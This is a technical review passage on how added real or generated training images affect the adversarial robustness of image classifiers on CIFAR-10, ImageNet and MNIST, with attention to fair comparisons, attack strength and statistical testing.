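For their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten categories and an eleventh, "none of these". To keep test data out of training, they removed every Tiny Image that was nearly identical to a CIFAR-10 test image. They then took the 50,000 images with the highest classifier scores in each category, though many of those selected as frogs or deer show something else. With these 500,000 images added to the training data, a WRN-28-10 (a wide residual network with 28 layers, ten times the usual width) had 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under a tuned PGD attack. The released TRADES model, a slightly deeper network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, had 84.9% and 55.4%.

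Uesato and colleagues also selected 500,000 images from Tiny Images, but adding theirs hurt robustness. They chose the images by search keyword and by the confidence of a classifier with no eleventh category. The next table shows results for their 34-layer network at 8/255 under 20-step PGD and under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that aims at each wrong category in turn.

| Extra images | Clean | 20-step PGD | MultiTargeted |
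|---|---|---|---|
| None (released TRADES model) | 84.92 | 57.11 | 52.58 |
| 100K | 86.04 | 59.41 | 52.64 |
| 200K | 85.85 | 62.18 | 53.35 |
| 500K | 78.34 | 58.04 | 48.99 |

They attribute the drop at 500K to the larger share of images outside the ten categories. This is plausible because a lower confidence threshold admits worse matches, but the two groups also used different losses and batch sizes. Either way, the number of added images is hard to interpret without the rule used to select them.

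The difference between the two attack columns matters even more for judging datasets. Training with 200K extra images gives a 5.07-point gain over TRADES under 20-step PGD, but only 0.77 points under MultiTargeted. The paper treats the networks as the same architecture because both have 34 layers, but its own is a little narrower, so even the 0.77 isn't purely an effect of the images.

### First reports against AutoAttack

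The groups also tested their models with different attacks. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on four of the released models, which makes their scores comparable. Three of these are Carmon and colleagues' 62.5% model, Uesato and colleagues' best model (106 layers), and a model that Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet. The fourth is TRADES, which Croce and Hein tested at the nearly identical budget of 0.031.

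| Training data | First reported | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 + 500K Tiny Images | 62.5 | 59.53 | 2.97 |
| CIFAR-10 + 200K Tiny Images | 56.30 | 56.03 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 54.92 | 2.48 |
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES) | 56.43 | 53.08 | 3.35 |

The robust accuracy of the model with 200K Tiny Images barely changed under AutoAttack because its developers had already evaluated it with MultiTargeted. In the first reports, it trails the ImageNet model by 1.1 points and is level with TRADES, which used no extra data. Under AutoAttack, it leads the ImageNet model by 1.1 points and TRADES by 2.95, and its gap to the 500K model shrinks from 6.2 points to 3.5. Only the 500K model's lead over TRADES stays about the same (6.07 points, then 6.45), because PGD overestimated the robustness of both by similar amounts.

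Using only one of AutoAttack's attacks can rank models in the wrong order. Under untargeted Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, the 200K model has 62.03% robust accuracy and the 500K model has 60.64%. Targeting nine wrong classes lowers these to 56.27% and 59.54%, which reverses the order.

AutoAttack makes the robustness measurements more reliable, but it doesn't remove the other differences between the models. The 200K model has 106 layers, the 500K model has 28, and their training losses differ, so the 3.5-point gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the additional 300,000 images.

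### From collected images to generated ones

A generative model can produce as many new training images as computing time allows, and these can make a classifier more robust even when the generator is trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs as the classifier. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared three generators using a WRN-28-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. Images from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, raised robust accuracy by 6.29 points over the original photographs alone. Images from BigGAN, which learned by trying to fool a second network, added 1.55 points, and those from VDVAE, which decodes random codes into images, added 1.07.

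Those gains depend on the mixture of photographs and generated images. The researchers tried many proportions and compared the best for each generator. In later work with 1 million diffusion images, a common choice is a ratio of 0.3, or three photographs for every seven generated images in a batch. At that ratio, a million training examples include each of the 50,000 photographs six times and each generated image 0.7 times on average, so each photograph is used more than eight times as often as each generated image. In one comparison, training on a million generated images alone gave a more robust model than training on the 50,000 photographs alone.

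*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used generated images to reach 66.10% robust accuracy, above the 65.87% of the best model that used collected images. As with Tiny Images, a standard classifier supplied the pseudo-labels. The paper attributes the success of diffusion models to coverage. Of the generators it compared, diffusion models produced the samples closest to the real data, measured by distance to the test images in another network's feature space. The paper reports a gain of 8.96 points over the best earlier model without external data. The 6.29-point gain above is a better estimate of what the images contribute, because that comparison kept the network the same.

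Two years later, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the generator with a newer one that produces better images in about 20 steps. One of their models reached 70.69% at ℓ∞ 8/255, and another reached 84.86% at ℓ2 128/255. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that image quality is the essential factor. They cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, which they suggest may also matter. The extra SVHN images were also easier than the core set, so neither case separates the effect of adding more images from the effect of adding easier ones. A direct test would compare adding easy images with adding the same number of hard images from the same generator.

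The February 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues also tabulates CIFAR-10 models trained with zero to 50 million synthetic images. All of them were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, and their robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

| Synthetic images | Network | Epochs | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 |
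|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 200 | 84.62 | 55.27 | 62.28 |
| 1M | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 | 66.70 |
| 1M | WRN-28-10 | 800 | 91.43 | 63.96 | 66.72 |
| 20M | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44 | 67.31 | 70.25 |
| 20M | ViT-B/2 | 500 | 92.21 | 66.41 | 70.08 |
| 50M | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 69.78 |
| 50M | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 | 72.00 |

Robust accuracy at 8/255 rises by 16 points from the top row to the bottom, but hardly any two rows differ only in their images. Going from 1M to 20M images on WRN-28-10 adds 3.35 points but also triples the training length. Going from 20M to 50M on ViT-B/2 adds 4.9 points with four times the training. A network may well need the extra training to benefit from so many images, in which case the gains can't be divided between the images and the computing time.

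The models rank differently in the ℓ2 column. WRN-70-16 with 50M images leads WRN-28-10 with 20M by 3.4 points under ℓ∞ but trails it by half a point under ℓ2. The paper's ImageNet experiments show the same dependence on the norm more clearly because the network stays fixed. Adding 4 million generated images to the training of a ViT-B/16 raised its robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255 from 51.62% to 54.88% but lowered it at ℓ2 2.0 from 53.26% to 50.75%.

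The paper's highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 72.03% at ℓ∞ 8/255, with 95.13% clean accuracy. The ViT-B/2 reached this with 50M images and an additional loss that pulls the classifier's internal activations towards those of a diffusion model. A 2024 scaling study by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues built on the recipe of Wang and colleagues and reported about 74%. Models that use generated images now lead the best 2019 model by more than 14 points under AutoAttack.

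### What has to be matched

The following table compares changes to the training data with other changes. Each row compares two models under the same attack, at ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The attacks differ between rows, so the sizes of the differences are only roughly comparable from row to row.

| Change | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Add 500K Tiny Images (baseline stopped early) | 54.1 → 62.5 | +8.4 |
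| Add 1M diffusion images | | +6.29 |
| Add BigGAN images | | +1.55 |
| Go from 200K to 500K Tiny Images, loosely selected | 53.35 → 48.99 | −4.36 |
| Use another recipe and stop early, no extra images | 50.8 → 54.1 | +3.3 |
| Blank out random squares in training images (Cutout) | 47.5 → 51.2 | +3.7 |
| Deepen the network from 34 to 106 layers | 53.35 → 56.30 | +2.95 |
| Double the training length, 1M generated images | 63.35 → 63.96 | +0.61 |

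A well-chosen set of extra images has the largest effect, but several ordinary training choices are worth more than the images from BigGAN.

**Early stopping.** Without extra data, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 overfits, so that robust accuracy on new images peaks and then falls while clean accuracy keeps improving. Carmon and colleagues saw this with 50,000 photographs but not with 550,000 images. Training on the smaller set with the recipe they used for the larger one gave 50.8% robust accuracy in one appendix and 47.5% in another, apparently under the same settings. Training on it with the published TRADES settings and choosing the best checkpoint gave 54.1%. The 500,000 extra images therefore add 15.0, 11.7 or 8.4 points, depending on the baseline. The fairest figure is 8.4, because it compares the larger set with the smaller one at its best. Testers should choose the checkpoint on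 images held out from training, as Uesato and colleagues did with 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so that the test set is not used to choose it.

**Network size.** Uesato and colleagues gained 2.95 points by training deeper networks on the same data, almost four times the 0.77 points that the data had added at 34 layers. The shallower network was underfitting, since its robust accuracy was low even on its training images. This is a reason to compare datasets at two or three network sizes.

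**Number of updates.** Carmon and colleagues limited adversarial training to 39,000 updates because of its cost, with 128 photographs and 128 pseudo-labelled images in each batch. The network saw each photograph about 100 times and each pseudo-labelled image about ten times. They expected longer training to help somewhat. When they cut the pseudo-labelled set to 40,000 images and kept the same settings, the model did worse than the baseline, which they attributed to settings that didn't suit so few images. They don't infer a trend from the curve of robustness against data, because it might look quite different if training were tuned for each size.

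**Weight decay and the loss.** Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. None of these studies varies it alone with and without extra images, so the size of its effect here is unknown. The weight β in the TRADES loss has been studied more. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) found that large models with a million generated images do well with a β of 3 or 4, which raises clean accuracy and leaves AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged. Earlier work without generated images found otherwise, and Carmon's group used 6. If the best setting depends on the data, giving both datasets the same setting favours one of them. It is fairer to tune each dataset's training over the same range of settings, with the same number of trials, and to report the results for the shared settings as well.

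The models being compared must also be trained with the same perturbation size. Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Training*, found on small networks that a model trained at one size is weak against larger perturbations and loses accuracy unnecessarily against smaller ones. If one dataset's model is trained at 4/255 and the other's at 8/255, which dataset looks better can depend on the perturbation size used in testing. A shared training size can still suit one dataset better. Carmon and colleagues chose 4/255 for SVHN because training at 8/255 gave weak and inconsistent results, and at that size their attack was still finding new failures after 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-10 they also tested the final models at sizes from about 2/255 to 10/255, and the model trained with extra images did better across the whole range.

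### When adversarial training loses

All the gains so far came with adversarial training, under which the 500,000 Tiny Images raised robust accuracy by 8 points. With standard training, the same images raised clean accuracy from 96.0% to 96.4%, but robust accuracy at 8/255 stayed at zero.

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, found a case where adversarial training gives lower robust accuracy than standard training. They studied directed attacks, which target the part of the image that identifies its class. On CIFAR-10, the attacker blacks out a 2 × 2 square of pixels wherever it does the most damage. The test tries every position, so a weak search cannot overstate a model's robustness. With only 500 training images, 50 per category, they obtained these accuracies, converted here from error rates in percent.

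| Network | Clean, standard | Clean, adversarial | Robust, standard | Robust, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 56 | 48 | 36 | 34 |
| ResNet50 | 55 | 47 | 38 | 32 |
| VGG11 | 60 | 52 | 45 | 37 |
| VGG16 | 59 | 50 | 40 | 35 |

Adversarial training made the networks less likely to change their answers under attack, but it also made them wrong more often before any attack, and this loss was larger than the gain. With enough training images, adversarial training performed better overall.

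Their linear model explains why. One input carries the signal, at +6 or −6 depending on the category, and the other 999 inputs are noise. The attacker may move the signal by 4. Adversarial training in effect fits the data after this move, with the signal at ±2, so the classifier relies less on the signal and more on accidental patterns in the noise. With 50 training examples, the formula in the paper gives a robust error of about 0.4% for standard training and about 19% for adversarial training. More examples would weaken the accidental patterns.

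The experiment shows a reversal in the ranking of training methods. Its CIFAR-10 subsets differ only in size, so it doesn't show that the ranking of two different datasets can reverse too, but this is easy to imagine. Suppose set A has 500 clean photographs and set B has 5,000 blurrier ones, and standard training gives robust accuracies of 40% for A and 38% for B. Adversarial training might lower A's accuracy to 35% and raise B's to 45%, making B the better dataset. The experiment's finding is limited to directed attacks and small samples. For ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 on the full CIFAR-10 set, adversarial training remains far ahead. Still, researchers who compare small datasets should train with both methods before ranking them.

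In this study the researchers tuned weight decay separately for each method. The best values for standard training were 100 to 300 times those for adversarial training, so a shared value would have disadvantaged one of them.

### Sampling error and paired tests

A test set is a sample of all the images that a model might meet. If the model's robust accuracy is p and the test has n images, the standard error of the measured figure is

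$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At p = 0.6, the standard error on the full CIFAR-10 test set is √(0.24/10,000) = 0.0049, or about 0.5 points. With 1,000 images it is about 1.5 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so for a measured 60% it runs from 59% to 61% on the full test set and from 57% to 63% on 1,000 images.

Robust accuracies can be hard to compare when they come from different attacks and test samples. Hendrycks and colleagues attacked the ImageNet-pretrained model in the AutoAttack table with 1,000 random restarts on a tenth of the test set and measured 52.9% robust accuracy, while AutoAttack measured 54.92% on the whole set. The two-point difference may mean that the first attack was stronger, but it is only 1.3 standard errors of the smaller test, so it could also be sampling error.

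If two models faced different test images, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.7 points at n = 10,000, and a one-point gap would prove little. In the CIFAR-10 studies both models face the same images, and a paired comparison uses this. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the images where they disagree count. Suppose the results under attack are:

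| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 5,650 | 350 |
| **A wrong** | 450 | 3,550 |

On 10,000 images, model A has 60% robust accuracy and model B has 61%. On 800 of these images only one model is right, B on 450 and A on 350. If the models were equally good, each would be right on about half of the 800. The standard error of the difference is about √800/10,000, or 0.28 points, so the one-point lead is 3.5 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. This calculation is usually called McNemar's test, and its statistic is (450 − 350)²/800 = 12.5, where anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, the models would disagree on 80, the standard error would rise to 0.9 points, and the same one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

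The calculation needs the result for every image after all the attacks have finished, but published tables give only the totals. If researchers released the per-image results, others could test small gaps, which are common, without repeating the attacks. In the table of Huang and colleagues, for example, three variants of the training loss scored 67.31%, 67.75% and 67.86% with 20M generated images and a WRN-28-10. These scores differ by at most about one standard error of a single score.

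### Several training runs

A paired test can show that one trained network is better than another, but not that it was trained on a better dataset, because training again with different random starting weights gives a different network. To compare datasets, researchers have to train several networks on each and compare the averages.

Published results vary little between training runs on large datasets. Three runs by Carmon and colleagues with 500,000 Tiny Images stayed within about 0.1 points of the median, and repeating the same attack on the same model changed the result by about 0.05 points. On SVHN, the spread was 0.4 points with the small training set and 0.1 points once they added the pseudo-labelled images. A model trained on less data may vary more, so it needs at least as many runs as the model trained on more.

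If each dataset has three runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.3 × √(2/3), or about 0.25 points. Because six runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the difference has to reach about 0.7 points to be significant at the 5% level. The SVHN and Tiny Images gains are well above that, but a gain of 0.6 points from doubling the training length would not be significant.

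Repeated runs measure only the randomness that the researchers let vary. Carmon and colleagues used the same labelling network and the same selected images for all their CIFAR-10 robust-training runs, so their 0.1-point spread leaves out the variation from both. Another selection from Tiny Images, or another million samples from the same diffusion model, would give a somewhat different dataset. If a claim is about a method of making training images rather than one particular set, each run should use a newly made set.

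## ImageNet models trained on photographs and on generated images

The CIFAR-10 studies added generated images to photographs and used adversarial training. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) studied a harder case, in which generated images replace the photographs and training includes no attacks. They gathered ImageNet models that other groups had trained on images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and compared these "synthetic clones" with well-known models trained on photographs. They attacked every model with FGSM and 20 steps of PGD at 1/255.

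Singh and colleagues don't name the norm, and they print the FGSM formula without the sign function, which is probably a misprint. The gradient for a single colour value is usually tiny, so adding 1/255 of it would hardly change an image, yet their FGSM cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 27%. With the sign function, every value moves by 1/255, which makes this an ℓ∞ budget.

ResNet-50 and ViT-B learned from labelled images. DINOv2, MoCo v3, MAE and the clone SynCLR learned from unlabelled images (self-supervised learning). Singh and colleagues then trained one linear layer on labelled ImageNet photographs to turn these four models' outputs into categories. CLIP and its clone SynCLIP learned to match images with captions, and classify an image by finding the category name that fits it best. The table gives percentages.

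| Model | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2M photographs | 80.12 | 26.95 | 16.71 | 20.85 |
| ResNet-50 clone | 1.2M generated | 42.89 | 2.12 | 1.27 | 2.96 |
| ViT-B | 1.2M photographs | 76.78 | 27.39 | 20.45 | 26.64 |
| ViT-B clone | 16M generated | 50.96 | 8.84 | 5.06 | 9.92 |
| DINOv2 | 142M photographs | 84.49 | 19.10 | 18.71 | 22.14 |
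| MoCo v3 | 1.2M photographs | 76.66 | 13.21 | 9.11 | 11.88 |
| MAE | 1.2M photographs | 67.59 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 1.98 |
| SynCLR | 600M generated | 80.46 | 7.31 | 6.18 | 7.68 |
| CLIP | 400M photographs | 68.27 | 8.75 | 6.31 | 9.24 |
| SynCLIP | 371M generated | 55.11 | 2.40 | 2.02 | 3.67 |

Under PGD, the ResNet-50 trained on photographs classifies 13 times as many images correctly as its clone. ViT-B classifies four times as many as its clone, and CLIP three times as many. Singh and colleagues conclude that the clones are significantly more vulnerable, especially those trained with labels, but call SynCLR "loosely comparable" to the self-supervised models trained on photographs.

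### Which pairs isolate the images

The two ResNet-50s have the same design and the same number of training images, but probably not the same training recipe. Singh and colleagues took their models trained on photographs from a public library. Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues trained the clone for *Fake it till you make it* (2022), running 100 epochs and cutting each image into one large and eight small crops. They also list two ResNet-50s trained on photographs, one with an ordinary recipe and 76.1% clean accuracy, the other with an improved recipe and 80.1%. The library model has 80.12% clean accuracy, which suggests it was trained with the improved recipe.

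The recipe matters because it can help one dataset more than another. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, Sariyildiz and colleagues found that the stronger cropping raised clean accuracy from 28.4% to 43.1% for models trained on generated images, but only from 86.6% to 87.4% for models trained on photographs. It is also unclear which generated images the clone learned from. Singh and colleagues describe prompts made of a category, its parent category and a random background, but the clone's 42.9% accuracy matches the result that Sariyildiz and colleagues report for prompts made of a category name and its dictionary definition.

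The ViT-B clone was trained on 16 million images, although the text of the paper mentions about one million. A version trained on one million reached 44% clean accuracy and about 6% under FGSM, or 0.14 of its clean accuracy. The model trained on photographs reached 27% under FGSM. The number of images therefore doesn't explain the gap, but the training recipe still might. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), who made the clone for *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, also trained ViT-B models on ImageNet photographs with identical settings. Those models would have been the natural comparison, but Singh and colleagues used the library's ViT-B.

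None of the self-supervised pairs isolates the effect of the training images. SynCLR was trained on 500 times as many images as MoCo v3 and with a different objective. The objective alone can make a large difference. MAE and MoCo v3 were both trained on the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, but they differ by almost eight points under PGD, more than twice the gap between MoCo v3 and SynCLR.

The best evidence is in Fan and colleagues' supplementary comparison of CLIP models. They trained one model on 371 million photographs with captions and another on images that Stable Diffusion generated for the same captions. Both models had the same network, number of epochs and other settings. The accuracies below are percentages. Those in the FGSM column are approximate because they are the clean accuracy multiplied by the published ratio.

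| Training images | Clean | FGSM ÷ clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 371M photographs | 66 | 0.12 | 8 |
| 371M generated | 55 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Either one, chosen at random for each caption | 66 | 0.12 | 8 |

These models differ only in their training images. The model trained on generated images alone was less robust to FGSM than the one trained on photographs alone, while training on both neither reduced nor improved robustness. Singh and colleagues report only this one-step attack for these models.

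### Relative robustness

Singh and colleagues judge models by relative robustness, the ratio of robust to clean accuracy, which is roughly the share of a model's correct answers that remain correct under attack.

However, the ratio can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A has 90% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, and model B has 60% and 36%. B has the higher ratio (0.6 versus 0.5), but A is the better choice because it is more accurate both with and without an attack.

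A model can also raise its ratio by becoming less accurate on clean images. If B misclassified another 200 clean images, all of which it already misclassifies under attack, its ratio would rise from 0.6 to 0.9. A classifier that gives every image the same answer has a ratio of 1, the highest possible.

Singh and colleagues' own results include a reversal of this kind. ConvNeXt, another model trained on photographs, gets more images right under PGD than ResNet-50 (17.51% against 16.71%), but its ratio is lower (20.47 against 20.85) because its clean accuracy is higher, at 85.52%. That difference is tiny, but a similar reversal occurs between two training sets. Fan and colleagues trained ViT-B models on 8 million images generated either from category names alone or from category names with captions. The model trained on images from category names alone had 50% clean accuracy and a ratio of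 0.17 under FGSM, and the model trained on images from names with captions had 59% and 0.16. Multiplying clean accuracy by the ratio gives robust accuracies of about 8.5% and 9.4%, so the second model got more images right under attack despite its lower ratio.

The ratio usually makes the less accurate model look more robust than it is, because a weak classifier tends to get the easy images right, and these probably take larger perturbations to misclassify. The ResNet-50, ViT-B and CLIP clones are all less accurate than their counterparts and still have much lower ratios, so this fault doesn't undermine the main finding.

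Comparing absolute drops in accuracy would be worse than comparing relative drops. Under PGD, ResNet-50 loses 63 percentage points and its clone trained on generated images loses 42, but the clone's accuracy was only 43% before the attack.

### Comparisons that allow for clean accuracy

The simplest alternative to the ratio is to report absolute robust accuracy beside clean accuracy. In the ResNet-50, ViT-B and CLIP pairs, the models trained on photographs are ahead on both, so no normalisation is needed to say which model is better. It remains unclear how much of the robustness gap reflects the gap in clean accuracy.

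To test whether lower clean accuracy explains the clone's weakness, researchers can compare models with equal clean accuracy, for example by giving the stronger dataset fewer images. Two of the CLIP models, one trained on 64 million photographs and the other on 371 million generated images, both had a clean accuracy of 55%. The ratio of FGSM accuracy to clean accuracy was 0.09 for the photographs and 0.04 for the generated images, so the models classified about 5% and 2% of test images correctly under FGSM. The clone's lower clean accuracy therefore doesn't account for its weakness. But the two CLIP models differ in more than the type of image. One was trained on almost six times as many images as the other, and Fan and colleagues used a higher learning rate and more weight decay for training sets below 100 million images.

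A third approach leaves the models unchanged and attacks only the images that both classify correctly, so both start from 100% accuracy. The drawback is that these images tend to be easy, because the weaker model must also classify them correctly. ResNet-50 is right on 80% of the test images and its clone on 43%. If both are right on 40%, and 14 of the 16.71 percentage points of accuracy that ResNet-50 keeps under PGD come from these shared images, its score is 14/40, or 35%, compared with 21% over all the images it classifies correctly. The clone scores at most 1.27/40, or about 3%.

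The test also leaves out the other half of what ResNet-50 can recognise, and ResNet-50's score would change if we paired it with a different clone. A shared subset is useful as an extra check if researchers report how many images it contains.

### Floor effects

Models trained without adversarial training have almost zero accuracy under attack at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compares a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with nearly identical clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, the ResNet-50 has 17.8% accuracy and DeiT-S has 22.1%. Both have 0.0% at 4/255, so testing only at that budget would miss the difference.

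This is a floor effect. When the perturbation budget is large enough to break every image, both models have zero robust accuracy, so the results don't show which model broke more easily. Suppose that model A's images start to fail at perturbation sizes spread evenly between 0 and 0.8/255, and model B's at sizes between 0 and 0.4/255. At 1/255, both models have 0% robust accuracy. At 0.2/255, A has 75% and B has 50%, and at 0.4/255, A has 50% and B has 0%. Dividing by clean accuracy can't recover the difference at 1/255, because both results are still zero.

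Comparing models trained without attacks therefore requires small perturbation budgets, or better, a whole distortion–accuracy curve that starts well below 1/255. At a budget of 0.001, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found robust accuracy of 55.4% for one small transformer and at most 30.0% for the convolutional networks it tested. Adversarially trained models can be compared at the usual budget of 4/255, where the best one in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) scored 62.3% under AutoAttack.

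Very small perturbation budgets can be used to compare models but do not represent realistic attacks, because saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase any change smaller than half a colour step.

### The MAE row and stronger attacks

MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, has 0.67% accuracy under FGSM and 1.34% under PGD in Singh and colleagues' table. Higher accuracy under PGD than under FGSM is a warning sign of a faulty attack. They don't report PGD's step size, which may be the cause. The anomaly hardly matters for MAE, whose accuracy is near zero either way, but it is a reason to rerun PGD on every model, since the other PGD figures may also be too high, and by different amounts. Swin-B, another model trained on photographs, has 48.59% accuracy under FGSM and 23.71% under PGD, while DINOv2's accuracy is nearly the same under both (19.10% and 18.71%).

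A stronger attack can greatly lower measured robustness at this budget. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, attacked five ViT-B/16 models with 20-step PGD and with AutoAttack (AA). The models had different pretraining, followed by ordinary training on ImageNet photographs. The figures are percentages.

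| Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AA, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AA, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

At 1/255, the budget that Singh and colleagues used, no model keeps more than 0.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the 11-point spread seen under PGD disappears. At 0.5/255 the models still differ, but PeCo drops from second under PGD to fourth under AutoAttack.

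The clones and their counterparts may therefore also be tied near zero at 1/255. The ResNet-50 figures are weak evidence for this too. Singh and colleagues' 16.71% under PGD at 1/255 is almost as high as the 17.8% that another ResNet-50, trained differently, kept under AutoAttack at a quarter of that budget. Even if the models are tied at 1/255, the photograph models could still be more robust at smaller budgets, which would have to be tested with AutoAttack.

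FGSM alone is not a substitute for a stronger attack such as PGD. *AEMIM* (2024) compares MAE with a modified version of it at several perturbation budgets. The modified version was only slightly better under FGSM but much better under 20-step PGD.

### Later studies

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison between photographs and generated images under stronger attacks, so the finding has not been confirmed or overturned. Huang and colleagues reported gains from adding diffusion images in 2026, but they used adversarial training, so their results don't contradict Singh and colleagues' finding.

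Other recent studies measure only clean accuracy, but they affect how widely the 2024 result applies. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 with the same recipe on 100,000 images from each of 13 generators, covering 200 ImageNet categories. Clean accuracy on real test photographs was 73.0% after training on photographs, 45.5% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 9.9% with Qwen-Image (2025). The prompts for these images contained only category names, and detailed captions written from real photographs narrowed the gap. Clean accuracy depends so much on the generator that a result for Stable Diffusion images can't be assumed to hold for generated images in general. With Qwen-Image, robust accuracy could be no higher than 9.9% at any budget, which would leave little room to measure differences in robustness.

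The test images also have to be real photographs. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures scored 97.9% on test images from the same generator. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) proved in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* that if a generator misses part of the real distribution, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on generated images and almost always wrong on the missing part. They built an extreme example, a classifier with 0.5% error on generated images and 99.25% error on ImageNet photographs. They call it an adversarial classifier, although it involves no attack on the images. For ordinarily trained networks, errors on generated images and photographs rose and fell together.

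Adamkiewicz and colleagues also ran a control that would suit a robustness test. Stable Diffusion generates images in a compressed form, then decodes them into pixels. The researchers compressed and decoded real photographs in the same way, then trained a model on the result. Clean accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but accuracy on images reduced to their fine detail fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. Because the original and processed photographs show the same scenes with the same labels, attacking both models at budgets below 1/255 would show whether losing fine detail is enough to make a model more fragile, or whether the weakness of the clones comes from the content of the images Stable Diffusion generates.

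## Digits against objects: models tested on different images

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparisons tested every model on the same images. Two other studies tested each model on images like those it was trained on. One, from 2021, compared models trained in the same way on two very different datasets. The other, from 2019, altered a dataset's pixel values step by step without changing its content.

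### Twenty paired networks

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio asked in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* whether models trained on MNIST digits are more robust than models trained on CIFAR-10 objects. They used standard training on three networks: LeNet (a small convolutional network), ResNet50, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 7,500 units. They trained each network 20 times per dataset from different random weights, and started each MNIST run from the same weights as its CIFAR-10 partner so that a lucky start couldn't favour one dataset.

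Shared weights require images of the same shape, so the researchers enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 32 × 32 pixels and copied the grey values into three colour channels. They also used the same learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of epochs for both datasets. In preliminary tests, models trained on the resized digits were slightly less robust than models trained on the original ones, but those tests used different architectures, so the cause is unclear.

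The attack was FGSM at nine ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3. ResNet50 had about 99% clean accuracy on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10, so the plain area under the accuracy curve would have favoured MNIST even without an attack. The researchers therefore normalised the area:

$$R=\frac{1}{f(\varepsilon_0)\,(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)}\int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1}f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

Here f(ε) is accuracy under attack at budget ε, and the interval runs from ε₀ = 0 to ε₁ = 0.3. Dividing by f(ε₀) corrects for clean accuracy, and dividing by the width of the interval puts the score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the attack never lowers accuracy.

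Suppose a digit model has accuracies of 100%, 60%, 20% and 20% at budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.14, so R = 0.14/(1 × 0.3) = 0.47. An object model with accuracies of 80%, 48%, 16% and 16% has a smaller area, 0.112, but R = 0.112/(0.8 × 0.3) is also 0.47, because both models lose the same share of their correct answers at every budget. R is relative robustness averaged over the budgets, so it has the same faults that come from dividing by clean accuracy.

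### Separating the picture from the task

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in their images and in what the model has to recognise. To separate these effects, Kunhardt and colleagues averaged each digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, pixel by pixel. They trained one set of networks to name the digit in the blended images and another to name the object. They drew new pairings throughout training so that the networks couldn't learn which digit image went with which photograph.

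The table gives the mean R of the 20 fully trained networks.

| Images | Task | ResNet50 | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits | 0.572 | 0.313 |
| Blended | Digits | 0.296 | 0.150 |
| CIFAR-10 | Objects | 0.139 | 0.034 |
| Blended | Objects | 0.084 | 0.023 |

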